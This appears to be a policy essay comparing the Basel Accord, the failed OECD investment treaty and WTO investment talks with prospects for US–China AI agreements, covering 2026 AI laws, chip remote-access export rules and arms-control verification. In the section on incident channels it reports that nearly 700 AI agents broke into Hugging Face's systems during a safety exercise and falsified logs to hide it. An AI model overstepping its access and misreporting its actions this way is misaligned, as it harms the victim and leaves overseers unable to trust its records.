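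Japanese banks had the most to lose. They held about a quarter of the assets of the world's twenty largest banks in 1981 and 70 percent in 1988, and American bankers blamed low capital requirements for this growth. Many Japanese banks owned company shares they had bought cheaply long before, and Japan's negotiators wanted 70 percent of the unrealized gains on these shares to count as capital. The Americans would allow 45 percent. The Germans, who had the strictest rules in the group, threatened to suspend the talks over the higher figure, and Japan gave way.

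The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision published *Proposals for International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Standards* in December 1987, and the G10 central bank governors endorsed the final text, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, in July 1988. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves.

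For example, a bank might have held $100 million each in Western government bonds, home mortgages and company loans. The bonds usually had a weight of zero, the mortgages 50 percent and the loans 100 percent. The weighted total was $150 million, so the bank needed $12 million of capital, including $6 million of core capital. A Japanese bank with $80 million of unrealized gains on shares could count $36 million of them, but only as supplementary capital, which could not exceed its core capital.

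The accord was not a treaty, and each country chose how to put it into effect. Some needed legislation. Governments had four and a half years to adjust, with an interim capital target of 7.25 percent at the end of 1990. A footnote recorded that one member still wanted only core capital to count, which had been Germany's position. A government could therefore accept the common minimum while openly disagreeing with parts of the accord, and it could keep stricter rules at home.

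American and British rules were already close when the two countries made their proposal, which probably explains why they agreed on a first text in a few months. German and Japanese rules were not close to theirs or to each other. The other states joined because of concessions and pressure.

### Common safety, or a bill for Japanese banks

Researchers disagree about whether the accord made everyone better off. Kapstein attributes the agreement to market changes, growing knowledge of the risks and leadership by powerful states. In *Between power and purpose* (1992), he attributes it to the power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain. Central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could become a global catastrophe, but did not at first agree on how to respond.

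Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that the Basel Accord produced joint gains. They argue that American politicians wanted to solve a domestic problem, and that the United States used the accord to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. On their account, agreement came only after Washington had used its power in financial markets to remove the status quo as an option.

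In support of that view, the president of the New York Federal Reserve told Congress that he particularly wanted to move Japan's capital standards closer to the emerging international ones. But a government interested only in hurting Japanese banks is unlikely to have offered to count 45 percent of their unrealized gains as capital. Japan's finance ministry also had trouble imposing capital rules on its own large banks, and some of those involved thought it welcomed foreign pressure as an excuse. If so, Japan resembles the governments at the Bonn summit, in that a faction at home already wanted what foreigners were demanding.

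The two accounts differ partly because they compare the accord with different alternatives. A powerful state can make an agreement more attractive by making the alternative worse. Japan may have preferred the situation in 1985 to the accord and still preferred the accord to being excluded from London and New York.

The United States has less room to pressure China over AI by threatening to close its market. Chinese developers have a large market at home and give many of their models away, so losing American customers would hurt them less than losing access to London and New York would have hurt a Japanese bank. The United States also already restricts the advanced chips they want, which leaves it less to threaten, though it could offer to relax those controls in exchange for an agreement.

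It is unclear whether the accord made banks safer. Simmons (2001) reports in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that by the end of 1993 the G10's international banks had more capital than the accord required, often much more. But the Cato Institute doubts that common capital rules achieved either of the accord's aims, sounder banks and fairer competition. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision itself warned that capital ratios alone could mislead, since a bank's soundness also depends heavily on the quality of its loans.

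### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding law on frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission has been able to fine the developers of such models since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice details how developers can comply.

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). In September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,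 which no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

China regulates AI through several measures, mainly the 2023 rules on generative AI services offered to the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly asks companies to cooperate.

| | Models covered | Safety framework | Testing before release | Incident reporting | Outside audit | Penalties |
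|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models, presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Duty to assess and reduce risk; written framework under the code | Developer's own tests, including simulated attacks | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
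| California | Above 10²⁶; the main duties apply to firms with revenue over $500 million | Must publish one | Developer's own assessment, with a published summary | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required, but firms must disclose any use of outsiders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Must publish one | Much as in California | 72 hours | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
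| White House order and accord | The most advanced systems | Internal controls, by promise | Government vetting, if the developer agrees | No legal duty | Outside auditor, by promise | None |
| China | Generative AI services for the public, whatever their size | Voluntary national guidance | Security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion | Serious cybersecurity incidents, within 1 to 4 hours | Not required; firms may assess themselves | Correction or suspension of service; fines under other laws |
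| South Korea | 10²⁶ and further criteria | Risk management throughout a model's life | Part of the risk assessment | Must monitor and respond to incidents | Not required | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| Japan | No threshold | Voluntary guidelines | Not required | Government may investigate | Not required | None |

California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same number, as did a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. No treaty required a common threshold. Lawmakers seem to have borrowed an existing figure, which was an easy way to make their rules similar.

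Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so computation thresholds need revision. Some researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues recommend a review every couple of months. If each government revises its threshold separately, two laws that matched when the agreement was signed could cover different models a year later.

Penalties already differ widely. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in Europe, $1 million for a violation in California and roughly $20,000 in South Korea. It would take the European duty more seriously even if the wording were the same everywhere.

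The rules in the table require companies to assess risks, publish their plans or report incidents. None limits how large a model a company may train. Most proposed treaties would go much further. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals to regulate models above thresholds of between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training operations, the lowest of which is 100,000 times below California's threshold. Existing American state and European law could largely support a treaty on publishing safety frameworks, but a cap on training would need new law in every host state.

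### Can Washington and Beijing warn each other?

Even the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September depends on domestic law, because a government can only pass on what it knows. In July, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government could have used the channel to warn China only if it had known about the break-in.

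OpenAI would first have needed a legal duty to report the incident. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, and another is death or injury after a developer loses control of its model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably fall outside all three. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Falsified logs might qualify, so OpenAI might have had to report the cover-up but not the break-in.

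The report would then go to California's Office of Emergency Services, up to 15 days after the company discovered the incident. That office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. New York's 72-hour limit will shorten this delay from January. Still, no federal statute requires AI developers as such to report incidents like this one to the federal government, which has the line of communication with Beijing.

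China's deadlines are much shorter. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. But these rules mainly concern damage to networks and data in China. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into an American hospital and left the developer's own systems intact, it isn't clear that the developer would have to report anything.

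Someone in each government also has to judge whether a technical report warrants a call to the other government. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. These officials would need permission to share what they learn, because a report on how an agent escaped may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that the other government could exploit.

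The United States lacks a federal duty to report break-ins whether or not anyone is hurt, and a reporting deadline set in hours. China lacks a clear duty to report harm that its developers' systems cause abroad. Both countries need rules on what officials may disclose and a common threshold for reporting. Without these, either president could still call the other, but he would know only what a company had chosen to tell him or what the victim had already made public.

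### The same duty with a different purpose

California and China both expect companies to assess a model before the public can use it. California's rules focus on mass casualties and enormous damage, while China's technical standard for public chatbots is largely about content, including political content. Under the Chinese standard, testers sample at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 percent must be acceptable. A model could pass this test and still help someone attack a power grid, or fail it because of answers about Chinese politics that no American regulator would object to.

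China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, discusses people losing control of AI systems. Chinese officials evidently know about the dangers that worry Californian legislators, but China's binding rules were written mostly to address other dangers. Counting both China and the United States as having "pre-release testing" would therefore overstate how similar their rules are.

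The bank supervisors had a similar problem with loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans that may go bad. This money can absorb unknown future losses only if it is not set aside for loans that have already failed. Countries made this distinction differently, and the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision admitted that the figures would be inconsistent at first. It gave itself until the end of 1990 to find a common definition. If it failed, such provisions could normally supply no more than 1.25 of the 8 percentage points in the required capital ratio.

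AI negotiators could use the same method by leaving most testing to national rules and agreeing on a joint test for one danger that both sides recognize, such as a model's ability to shut down a hospital's computers. Differences over political content would then matter much less.

### What a voluntary accord can support

The US government cannot reliably promise other governments that American companies will keep doing something they are free to stop doing. The White House accord has this weakness. If a company dropped its outside auditor, the president could object and might have other ways to pressure it, but the company would not have broken any law.

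Secrecy adds to the problem. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind the June order, which it described as a confidential process. If American advocacy groups could not read the rules, the Chinese government could not have judged the value of a promise based on them.

The Basel Accord was also voluntary between governments, and most of them kept to it, but British and American supervisors could enforce it at home by ordering a bank to raise capital and restricting its business if it refused. The US government currently has little legal power over the AI companies whose conduct it would be making promises about. A non-binding agreement with China, backed by a federal statute, would be stronger than a treaty without one.

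State laws fill part of the gap. California can fine most of the leading American developers, and its law will still apply if they abandon their promises to the White House. But California cannot make treaties, and the federal government cannot be sure that the state will keep its law. Trump has also tried to weaken such laws, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Newsday reported that he postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared that a policy similar to the June order could weaken America's technological lead. It seems unlikely that he would now ask Congress to turn the accord into law, though a serious accident could change that.

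### When similar rules make a treaty unnecessary

Countries may not need an agreement if they copy each other's laws anyway. To tell when this is the case, Simmons looks at rule changes in the dominant financial center and asks whether other countries gain by copying them and whether the center is harmed if they don't.

Other countries gained by copying the large countries' standard for bank capital. Once that standard existed, banks elsewhere risked looking unsafe without it, as the head of Australia's central bank observed. Many developing countries adopted the 8 percent rule although nothing obliged them to. In such cases, Simmons expects market pressure to be the main reason countries adopt the rule, with an international body mainly providing information and technical help. If countries that kept their old rules would not harm the leader, there is little reason to create such a body.

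With other rules, countries gain by doing the opposite. Her example is economic sanctions, where each country that stops selling to the target raises the profits of those that continue. If the holdouts also harm the leader, similar rules will not spread by themselves. She expects the leader to then apply pressure, often through an international institution that can monitor compliance and coordinate punishment.

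Rules that require developers to publish safety frameworks look more like the banking case. A developer that sells to cautious businesses may want to show that it meets the strictest standard, and countries can adopt such rules without losing much. A ceiling on training is closer to sanctions. If the United States and Europe imposed one, a third country could attract developers and investment by refusing, and models trained there could endanger everyone else. Most of the laws that have converged so far can spread without a treaty, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that governments would accept a common limit.

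## Counting the exporters of capital and technology

A government that hopes to attract business may refuse common rules, but one whose companies already sell or invest abroad has a reason to want those rules to bind foreign governments. Researchers developed this argument by studying foreign investment. A government whose companies own nothing abroad sees an investment treaty mainly as a set of limits on itself, but once they own foreign mines and factories, the treaty protects them too.

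Suppose a treaty is worth $1 a year to a country for every $100 its companies have invested abroad. It also costs the country 50 cents a year for every $100 that foreigners have invested there, because the government can no longer favor local firms. A country with $100 billion invested abroad and $400 billion of foreign investment at home would gain $1 billion a year and lose $2 billion, so it should refuse. If its companies' foreign investments grew to $300 billion, it would gain $3 billion a year and still lose $2 billion.

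An analyst can do this calculation for each necessary party, but it leaves out a good deal, since the main capital-exporting countries tried to write such a treaty among themselves in the 1990s and failed.

### The Multilateral Agreement on Investment, 1995–1998

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich market economies. In May 1995 its ministers ordered negotiations on a Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI), to finish within two years. Many pairs of countries already had investment treaties with each other, but there was no general treaty.

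According to Kurtz (2002), in *A General Investment Agreement in the WTO?*, the United States wanted the talks at the OECD because developing countries had resisted strong investment rules in world trade negotiations. The OECD's members seemed to think alike, and they supplied most of the world's foreign investment. The European Union, the United States and Japan still supplied 82 percent of it in 2000. Eight non-members, including Brazil and Argentina, later joined as observers, and any country could have signed the finished treaty.

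The draft required governments to treat foreign investors at least as well as local investors and those from any other country. This applied even to companies still seeking permission to enter. The draft also banned many of the conditions that governments attach to investment and required compensation for expropriation. Investors could take governments to international arbitration. The definition of "investment" covered shares, bonds, land, patents and contract rights as well as factories.

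Everything was open to foreigners unless a government listed an exception. General exceptions covered matters such as national security and public order, and the negotiators left out most of taxation. Each country could also list its own laws that it wanted to keep, but it had to shorten the list over time and could not add to it later, even to restore an exception it had given up. A government that did not list an exception for its film studios in 1998 might therefore have been unable to protect them in 2010.

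When the chairman asked governments for their exceptions in early 1997, the lists were surprisingly long for countries that were supposed to favor open markets. Kurtz thinks this method is poorly suited to investment because letting a foreign company buy a national one is politically much more sensitive than cutting a tariff.

Three disputes proved especially hard to settle:

- **Cuba.** The American Helms-Burton Act of March 1996 let Americans sue foreign companies that used property Cuba had confiscated from them. Canada and the European Union objected to the United States applying its law to their companies.
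- **Culture.** France and Canada wanted to exempt measures that protected their culture and languages. American film and media companies opposed this strongly.
- **Regional groups.** The European Union wanted its members to be able to treat one another's investors better than outsiders. The United States would accept this only as a listed exception.

The Europeans also wanted the treaty to bind the American states, and from early 1997 the negotiators spent much of their time on labor and environmental standards. Henderson (1999), a former head of the OECD's economics department, gives the fullest account of the talks in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*. He counts about 15 major new elements in the draft, excluding the disputed ones, and thinks the package as a whole was too much for governments to accept.

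### The campaign and the French withdrawal

Outsiders took little notice of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) at first. In August 1997 someone posted the confidential draft on the internet, and environmental groups, unions, churches and development charities organized against it across borders. At the campaign's height, about 50 websites were devoted to the MAI. When an Australian parliamentary committee asked for comments in March 1998, it received 792 submissions within about six weeks, most of them critical.

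The critics won changes to the text. Later drafts said that countries should not lower labor or environmental standards to attract investors, and that ordinary regulation did not count as expropriation. But these changes did not satisfy the opponents and made business groups less enthusiastic. Businesses had mainly wanted better access to countries outside the OECD, few of which seemed likely to sign.

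In October 1997 a French delegate still called the MAI "a reasonable agreement". Demonstrators marched in Paris in February 1998, many of them worried about French culture, and the government's tone changed. In the spring, OECD ministers paused the talks for six months. France used the pause to hold an inquiry led by Catherine Lalumière, a member of the European Parliament. Her report set at least seven conditions for continuing, including that only states could bring disputes and that enough non-OECD countries must join. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin withdrew from the negotiations on 14 October, calling the draft a threat to sovereignty and impossible to reform. The OECD announced on 3 December that the talks had ended.

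### Why it failed

Henderson blames both disagreement among the governments and the public campaign, and gives slightly more weight to the disagreement. He is a committed supporter of free investment and might prefer an explanation in which the critics' arguments mattered less, but the dates support him. Ministers had already missed their original deadline in May 1997, before the draft appeared online.

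Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, also finds many internal disagreements and an important role for the campaign. He argues that both the campaigners and the more moderate parliamentary inquiries misjudged what the treaty would have done. If he is right, a government cannot count on a treaty being approved just because it is harmless.

Kurtz puts more of the blame on the treaty's design. The negotiators had copied and extended the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement, which let companies challenge a wide range of regulations. He also points to the Asian financial crisis, which began in July 1997 and made a treaty that freed nearly all capital flows look risky. He cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, whose paper on the failure describes a related disagreement inside the talks. Some OECD delegations wanted to leave out shares and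 bonds bought purely as financial investments.

These explanations fit together fairly well. The internal disputes weakened the treaty, so each government had less to gain from it, and the campaign then made signing it more politically damaging. Australia, for example, already had a reputation for welcoming investors and would have gained little. The United States and the European Union settled one of the main disputes in May 1998, when they reached an understanding on the Helms-Burton Act, but this did not revive the talks.

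The case also shows two weaknesses in counting exporters. France exported capital but imported films, so its overall position was a poor guide to how it would act on culture. And the countries whose rules the exporters most wanted to change were not part of the negotiations.

### When the importers began to invest abroad

In 1999 developing countries supplied only about 8 percent of the world's foreign direct investment, which is investment that gives the owner some control over a business. By 2012 they were investing $426 billion a year abroad and developed countries $909 billion, according to *The case for a framework agreement on investment* (Hufbauer and Stephenson, 2014), so developing countries supplied about 32 percent of the two groups' total. China, Brazil and India had become major investors, and Hufbauer and Stephenson concluded that the world was now ready for an investment agreement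 at the World Trade Organization.

They proposed to start with willing countries and give the benefits only to members. The agreement would have included most of the MAI's protections but made arbitration between investors and states optional. They also argued that a single text would save negotiating time, because the WTO's 159 members could otherwise need 25,122 separate treaties. That figure counts each pair of countries twice. The correct number is 12,561, so the roughly 3,000 existing treaties covered nearly a quarter of the possible pairs instead of an eighth, but a single text would still have saved a lot of time.

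Shan (2015), in *The case for a multilateral or plurilateral framework on investment*, wrote that investment treaties were becoming more similar. New ones tended to combine investor protection with clearer wording, more detailed arbitration rules and clauses on health, safety and the environment. Shan suggested that the United States, the European Union and China could agree first and provide a model for other countries. At the time, developing countries received 55 percent of the world's foreign investment and supplied a third of it.

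### The test at the WTO

A group of WTO members started work on an Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement in 2017 and concluded a text in July 2023, with 112 participants. *The Political Economy of an Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement* explains the positions of China, Brazil and India. Under the text, governments are to publish their rules, simplify their procedures and help investors deal with officials, for example through a single website for permits. The text does not oblige them to admit any investor, and it leaves out both arbitration by investors and protection against expropriation.

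The exporter argument predicted China's position well. In 2015, China's yearly investment abroad overtook the investment it received, and it became one of the agreement's main sponsors. Its companies would save time and money if other countries simplified their permits. But China also supported easier procedures because such procedures had worked at home, and it chose an undemanding text partly because many governments were suspicious of Chinese investors.

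Brazil fits this pattern less well, because it submitted the first full draft while still receiving more investment than it made. Its legislature had refused to ratify traditional investment treaties in the 1990s, and in 2015 the government began signing a different kind that did not let investors take states to arbitration. The growth of Brazilian companies abroad seems to have helped, but so did the removal of the clauses Brazil disliked.

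India also had growing companies abroad, but it opposed the agreement. Indian officials feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, especially after foreign investors brought a wave of arbitration claims against India starting in 2010. They also wanted the WTO to finish older business first, above all on agriculture, on which two-thirds of Indians depended. India had accepted similar rules in a treaty with Brazil in January 2020, so its main objection was to having them at the WTO.

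The WTO needs consensus to add such an agreement to its rules. In February 2024 more than 120 members asked it to do so, but India, South Africa and Turkey blocked it by objecting. The United States had never taken part. The spread of foreign investment had brought many more countries into an agreement, but a much lighter one than Hufbauer and Stephenson had wanted.

### Guzman's reply

In 1998, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman gave a reason to expect trouble with stronger texts. Developing countries had signed hundreds of bilateral treaties that protected investors, yet they resisted the same protections when they negotiated as a group. He argued that a bilateral treaty helps a country attract investment that might have gone to its neighbors, an advantage it loses when a treaty binds them all equally.

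Suppose two countries compete for factories worth 10 units. A country that promises investors strong protection loses 3 units because it gives up some freedom to regulate.

| | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither promises protection | 5 | 5 |
| Only A does | 7 | 0 |
| Both do | 2 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both promise protection and get 2, although both would get 5 if they refused together. This is why the same governments can sign treaties one at a time and oppose a common one.

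Under the exporter argument, a common treaty in the example would also protect each country's own investors abroad. If that protection were worth more than 3 units, both countries would prefer the treaty to no protection. Guzman and the later writers therefore disagree mostly about the size of this gain. The WTO text suggests that in 2023 it was still too small, or too uncertain, for most developing countries to accept protection as a group.

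Guzman's assumption that investment treaties help a country attract capital is open to question. Foreign investment in Brazil grew quickly in the late 1990s and early 2000s although none of its investment treaties was in force, which convinced many Brazilian politicians that such treaties weren't needed to attract capital. If treaties give a country little advantage, countries compete less than in Guzman's example.

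The same competition can make countries want a common rule on AI if the rule limits what they offer. The two countries might, for example, rent computing power to AI developers, and each could attract customers by not asking who they are. A country that did so would suffer 3 units of harm from security risks and foreign anger. The payoffs are the same as before, but a common rule requiring both countries to check their customers would now raise each one's payoff from 2 to 5.

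Governments may fail to agree on a rule like this even when it would help them all. The MAI negotiators tried to limit the subsidies that countries offer investors, which should have saved every country money, but they found this difficult too. A rule on checking customers also works only if it covers the countries those customers could easily move to.

### Who sells what in AI

AI involves many more kinds of exports than foreign investment does, and no country makes everything it needs for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, largely to American designs.

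| Economy | Sells or invests abroad | Relies on others for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, chip-making tools, cloud services, closed models, capital | Chips made in Taiwan, Dutch machines, some foreign capital |
| China | Open-weight models, cloud services, refined rare earths | The best chips and tools, computing power abroad |
| Taiwan | Production of advanced chips | Foreign tools and designs |
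| Netherlands | Chip-printing machines | Chips, cloud services, most leading models |
| Japan | Chip-making tools and materials, capital | Chips, cloud services, most leading models |
| South Korea | Memory for AI chips, some models | Foreign tools and AI processors |
| United Arab Emirates | Capital, computing power, some open-weight models | American chips |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Computing power | Chips, and much of the money for data centers |

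The Gulf states resemble the new capital exporters of the 2010s. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic. Both governments therefore have a stake in the profits of American developers as well as in their own data centers. They would probably welcome rules that better protected foreign investments in AI, but a limit on training could reduce the value of their shares.

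Capital exporters mostly share one goal, the safety of their property abroad, but AI exporters have different goals. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models (the numbers that let anyone run them) would take away one of China's main AI exports and help American companies that sell access to closed models. A rule guaranteeing access to chips would have the opposite effect. The two leading exporters could therefore both have a large stake in common rules and still want opposite rules.

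Security also complicates the calculation. A capital exporter usually asks other governments to remove restrictions, but in AI the biggest exporter, the United States, imposes the most important restrictions itself.

### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to chips sent to third countries for entities headquartered in China. Chinese companies could not buy the chips, but they could apparently rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve these customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

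The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has now tried to stop this with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

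A supplier anywhere in the world now needs an American license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 and the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

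That is enough to run a useful service but not to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit work, 750 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for risky models, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. If a Chinese developer rented a smaller amount in each of several data centers, the rule would add together the sites that shared work over a network.

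The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data center in Malaysia switches to serving a large Chinese developer, its operator must get a license, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data center checks who owns its customers. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or videos.

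Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the buyer is American. About 40 countries already faced this requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies, and chip designers in Israel may also face disruption (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

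The United States formally cancelled President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule would have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models. American controls therefore apply mainly to chips and computing power, and much less to the models themselves.

The new rule may not survive. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was a service its export rules did not cover, and it asked Congress for a law extending its authority to remote access. It now claims its 2023 rule already banned much of this business. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. If a court ruled against the bureau, Washington would have a weaker tool to use or trade away in negotiations.

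### More partners and more rivals

The rule shows how much one exporter can do without a treaty. Washington could restrict what happens in Malaysian data centers without Malaysia's consent because those data centers need American chips. The Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

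This power lasts only while buyers have no other supplier. The United States has needed partners even for its controls on chip-making tools, since Dutch and Japanese companies also sell them. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict sales of advanced tools to China, and later did so under their own laws. None of the three governments published the agreement. It was in effect a plurilateral agreement among exporters, though the Dutch and Japanese accepted it partly under American pressure.

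An agreement not to sell a technology becomes harder to keep as the number of exporters grows. Suppose customers would spend $10 billion a year on a tool that all its suppliers have agreed not to sell. With two equal suppliers, each gives up $5 billion, and one that breaks the agreement could earn $10 billion, twice its normal sales. With five, each gives up $2 billion, and one that breaks the agreement could still earn $10 billion, five times its normal sales. Huawei has already tried to sell Chinese AI chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. If these chips become good enough for training large models, a country that dislikes American terms could buy them instead.

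New exporters also have more to lose if there are no rules. South Korea's memory makers and the Gulf's investment funds both suffer when export rules change suddenly. Malaysia could gain from knowing that Thailand and Indonesia must ask customers the same questions it does. These governments have more reason to join an agreement that makes trade more predictable than one that shrinks the market.

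An analyst should list what each state buys and sells that a proposed agreement would affect, rather than all its exports. The analyst should then ask what a state could earn by staying out after the others had joined. If the agreement set common customer checks for data centers, the United States and the countries that rent out computing power could plausibly all gain, but China would lose if the checks served only to exclude its companies. If the agreement limited training, chip sellers, cloud companies and investors would all lose sales or profits, so only compensation or fear of the technology could persuade their governments to join.

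### What middle powers have proposed

A middle power can influence other states but cannot set the terms alone. Middle powers helped start the WTO investment talks, where Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia jointly submitted one of the early proposals. On AI, their governments have made two rather different kinds of proposal.

Some agreements would spread AI and its benefits, which mostly involves exporters doing more business. In 2025 South Korea, as host of the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, got both the United States and China to accept an initiative on AI skills, adoption and investment in infrastructure. India's declaration at the New Delhi summit in 2026 had similar aims and also won support from both countries.

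Other proposals would create common institutions or limits. Costa Rica and Spain led the UN negotiations that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. That year Brazil, as chair of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, obtained a statement calling for the UN to be at the center of AI governance. Brazil later backed the proposal for binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States has opposed that proposal and the UN panel.

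Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers have much leverage, and he seems right about most of them, which can offer little that Washington or Beijing needs. His doubts are less convincing for the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies could slow every frontier developer by withholding machines, chips or memory. But withholding these products would badly hurt the companies themselves, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American technology that some of the products contain. So far the Dutch have used their position mainly to support an American policy.

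The Southeast Asian countries that rent out computing power could try a smaller agreement, adopting one set of customer checks and offering it to Washington in exchange for easier licenses. They have a reason to cooperate because they compete for the same customers and now face the same American license rules. They already belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024. But China, a major customer and trading partner, could punish them for helping to enforce an American restriction.

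## Checking whether compliance can be verified

Common rules for checking data center customers would be worth little to Washington if it couldn't tell whether Malaysian operators were following them. The same is true of any limit that one government accepts because another does. Governments have often refused to let the other side use verification methods that would have worked, so better instruments alone may not solve the problem.

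### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let rivals inspect wherever they like because an inspector looking for banned weapons also learns about permitted ones, how well they are guarded and what the state lacks. The rival can use this knowledge in a war or an arms race. Such inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree on arms limits. Governments spend about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces, although rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less by agreeing on limits.

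A deal needs monitoring that is good enough to make states expect to lose by cheating, but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal.

In the model, state A watches state B, which could arm in secret. Each period, a secret effort costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. The agreement is worth *S* more to the two states together than having none, and A can offer B up to that amount for complying. B would be better off by *G* if it were newly armed than if A caught and punished it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B complies if

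[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.2. Cheating is then worth 5, and A needs about a 38 percent chance of detection to deter it. If B can finish the job faster, so that *λ* rises to 0.3, A needs about a 71 percent chance.

Suppose satellites and spies give A a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation by B, and each site that B opens to inspectors adds 6 percentage points. Suppose also that A would be tempted to attack or race once it had seen more than five sites.

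| Situation | Sites B must open | Sites B can safely open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies alone give A 40 percent | 0 | 5 | Deal without inspections |
| They give A 20 percent | 3 | 5 | Deal with inspections |
| The same, but B can arm faster (*λ* = 0.3) | 9 | At most 5 | No deal |
| *λ* = 0.2, but each site reveals twice as much | 3 | 2 | No deal |

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on monitoring taking few resources compared with arming. Gan's model assumes the opposite, and cooperation ends because monitoring takes too many resources. Coe and Vaynman's result also depends on arming being a waste both sides would like to avoid, so it would not hold if the two governments were in a deadlock over AI.

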